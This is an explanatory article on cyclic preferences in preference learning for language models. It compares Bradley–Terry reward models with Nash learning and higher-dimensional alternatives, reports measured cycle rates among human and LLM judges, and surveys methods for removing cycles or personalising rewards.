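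In the simplest version, each answer has two numbers, which place it on a circle. The score for one answer against another is the sine of the angle between them, so an answer beats everything less than half a turn behind it. Three answers spaced a third of a turn apart form a cycle, with a score of 0.87 for each win. If these scores are multiplied by 0.8 and replace r(x) − r(y) in the Bradley–Terry formula, each win has a probability of two thirds.

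Two numbers per answer can't represent every pattern of preferences. Suppose a fourth answer beats all three answers in the cycle. Those three would have to lie within the half-circle behind the fourth, but answers within a half-circle form an order, so they can't form a cycle. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proves that 2k numbers per answer are enough to represent any pattern among k answers.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) tested this case by constructing a cycle from ratings of different qualities, such as honesty and helpfulness, and adding an answer that was best on all of them. The version with two numbers failed to learn the cycle. A model that represents the ordered and cyclic parts separately identified the best answer faster and ended up more accurate. These models can therefore learn cycles from data built to contain them, but whether they improve on Bradley–Terry in practice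 depends on how often real judgements form cycles.

*Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2025) develops a related statistical model and reports that it outperforms Bradley–Terry in simulations and on real data.

### How often judgements form cycles

Liu and colleagues simulated ways of dividing a population among the six possible orders of three answers, and about 6 per cent of the divisions produced a cycle. They also proved that, if at least three annotators rank the answers at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. The chance that one answer beats all the others falls towards zero.

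Both results still hold if some answers are more popular than others, as long as the differences stay within fixed limits. That condition is less plausible for a factual question, where one correct answer may be far more popular than any number of wrong ones. A cycle among poor answers would also do little harm, because training aims at the best ones.

Evidence from human judgements is harder to find, because preference data are usually sparse and a cycle among three options can appear only if annotators have compared all three pairs. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examines people's votes between language models on the public website Chatbot Arena. Among the models selected, GPT-4 beat each of the others more than half the time, but the models did not form a total order. A Nash policy would choose GPT-4's answers regardless of how the other models compared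 with each other.

Researchers have measured cycles more often in language models that act as judges. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two judges compare answers from sets of three models, and *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates for three judges of long answers to questions:

| Judge | Rate of cycles | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% | Xu and colleagues |
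| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |
| Llama-4 | 12.2% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |
| Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |

A judge that tossed a fair coin for each pair of three answers would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo did not do much better. Xu and colleagues suspect that it could not tell which answers were better and was influenced by biases such as the order in which they appeared. GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles when all three models were similarly good, which also fits the idea that cycles arise when answers are close in quality. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 models when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgements over all the prompts.

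*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds significantly more intransitivity in language models' choices than random variation around one ranking would produce. This holds for every combination of model and dataset, after controlling for the order of the options, their labels and changes in the system prompt. As the title suggests, a model may combine several rankings, much as a person's tastes may vary from day to day.

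Published rates of cycles are not always comparable. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) reports both the share of triples that form a cycle and the share of documents with at least one cycle. Ten answers form 120 triples, so a single cycle makes up 0.8 per cent of a document's triples but is enough for the document to count in the second measure.

### Keeping a single score

These rates give engineers a good reason to keep using reward models. If most cycles come from close calls and careless judgements, a model that can represent every cycle will also learn the accidental ones, while a single score averages them out. Xu and colleagues used this averaging to improve the ranking of language models. They compared each model with all the others, rather than with one fixed baseline, and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the results. The rank correlation with human votes in Chatbot Arena rose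 from 95.0 to 96.4 per cent.

Single scores are also simpler to use, since an engineer can score 100 answers and pick the best without comparing them in pairs. They make an assistant's behaviour more predictable too. Someone asking about the dose of a medicine would not want the assistant to choose at random among three answers, even if annotators' preferences among them formed a cycle.

A reward model can still be unstable in another way, because a small change in who the annotators are may reverse its behaviour. Munos and colleagues give an example with three groups. The first prefers x to y, the second y to z, and the third z to x. Each group is evenly split on every other pair, as if its members had a gap there and picked at random. If training goes all the way to the highest score, the policies are:

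| Sizes of the three groups | Reward model | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| 32%, 34%, 34% | Always y | 34% x, 34% y, 32% z |
| 34%, 33%, 33% | Always x | 33% x, 33% y, 34% z |

A penalty for moving away from the starting model would make the switch less abrupt. But if a company always chose the highest-scoring answer, recruiting a few new annotators could change the answer every user gets.

Another option is to remove the cycles from the data before fitting scores. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) treats cycles as signs of inconsistent labels, and corrects or gives less weight to judgements that conflict with a reward model checked against human-verified data. The resulting labels agreed with people 93 per cent of the time on objective questions and 84 per cent on subjective ones, compared with 81 and 76 per cent for human annotation alone. The method also curates the data in other ways, so these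 gains may not come from removing cycles. *ELSPR* (2025) proposes a similar clean-up for the data used to train judges.

The most direct way to repair cyclic preferences is to remove as few comparisons as possible. In a forum post, niplav represents each preference as an arrow between two options, removes the smallest set of arrows that breaks every cycle, and then adds arrows until the options form a complete order. The post includes a proof that this always yields the orders that differ from the original preferences by the fewest arrows.

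Removing any one arrow breaks the cycle among x, y and z. The data don't favor any of these three repairs, and each overrules two thirds of the annotators on one pair. Completing the order also fills any gaps in the original preferences, which may create comparisons that nobody made. The post's alternative, a *Hodge decomposition*, splits the comparisons into a part that scores can represent and a cyclic remainder. For x, y and z, the scores are equal and the remainder contains all of the comparison data, so an engineer would at least know that the equal scores come from a cycle.

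### One person's cycle and a crowd's

The right way to treat a cycle depends on whether individuals have cyclic preferences or the cycle appears only when their judgments are combined. A cycle of two-thirds majorities can come from three equal-sized groups with transitive preferences, or from people who each have cyclic preferences but give the wrong answer a third of the time. If each annotator judges only one pair, we can't tell these cases apart from the data.

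Asking each annotator about all three pairs can distinguish the two cases. In the first case, people who answer accurately never give a cycle. In the second, (2/3)³, or about 30 per cent, would give the whole cycle, and another 4 per cent would give its reverse. Similarly, according to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per annotator can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split between strong opposing views, but two can be enough under certain conditions.

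If the cycle comes from pooling different people's preferences, the best response may be to stop pooling them. The even mixture gives each person their favourite answer a third of the time and their least favourite just as often. An assistant that knew each user's ranking could give everyone their favourite every time. Halpern and colleagues survey methods for learning a separate reward for each user or group, but warn that personalisation can reinforce users' existing views. Personalisation also can't help when everyone must share one result, as the delegates did with their budget.

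Personalising a model does not remove a cycle in one person's preferences. Liu and colleagues assume that individuals never have such cycles because, they argue, it would be impossible to align a model with someone who did. That claim is too strong, because a policy can still give her a lottery over answers that no other lottery beats. But she might prefer another answer to the one she receives, so a developer should first find out whether she stands by her choices once she has seen that they form a cycle.

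Cycles in a language model's judgements are a different case when the model is used only as a substitute for human judges. Munos and colleagues suggest using a language model's judgements to initialise the preference model and then refining it with human data. Any cycles that remain after refinement may become part of the training target, even though no annotator has those preferences and pooling the annotators' preferences would not produce them. In this case, the developer has good reason to repair the data or ask more people.
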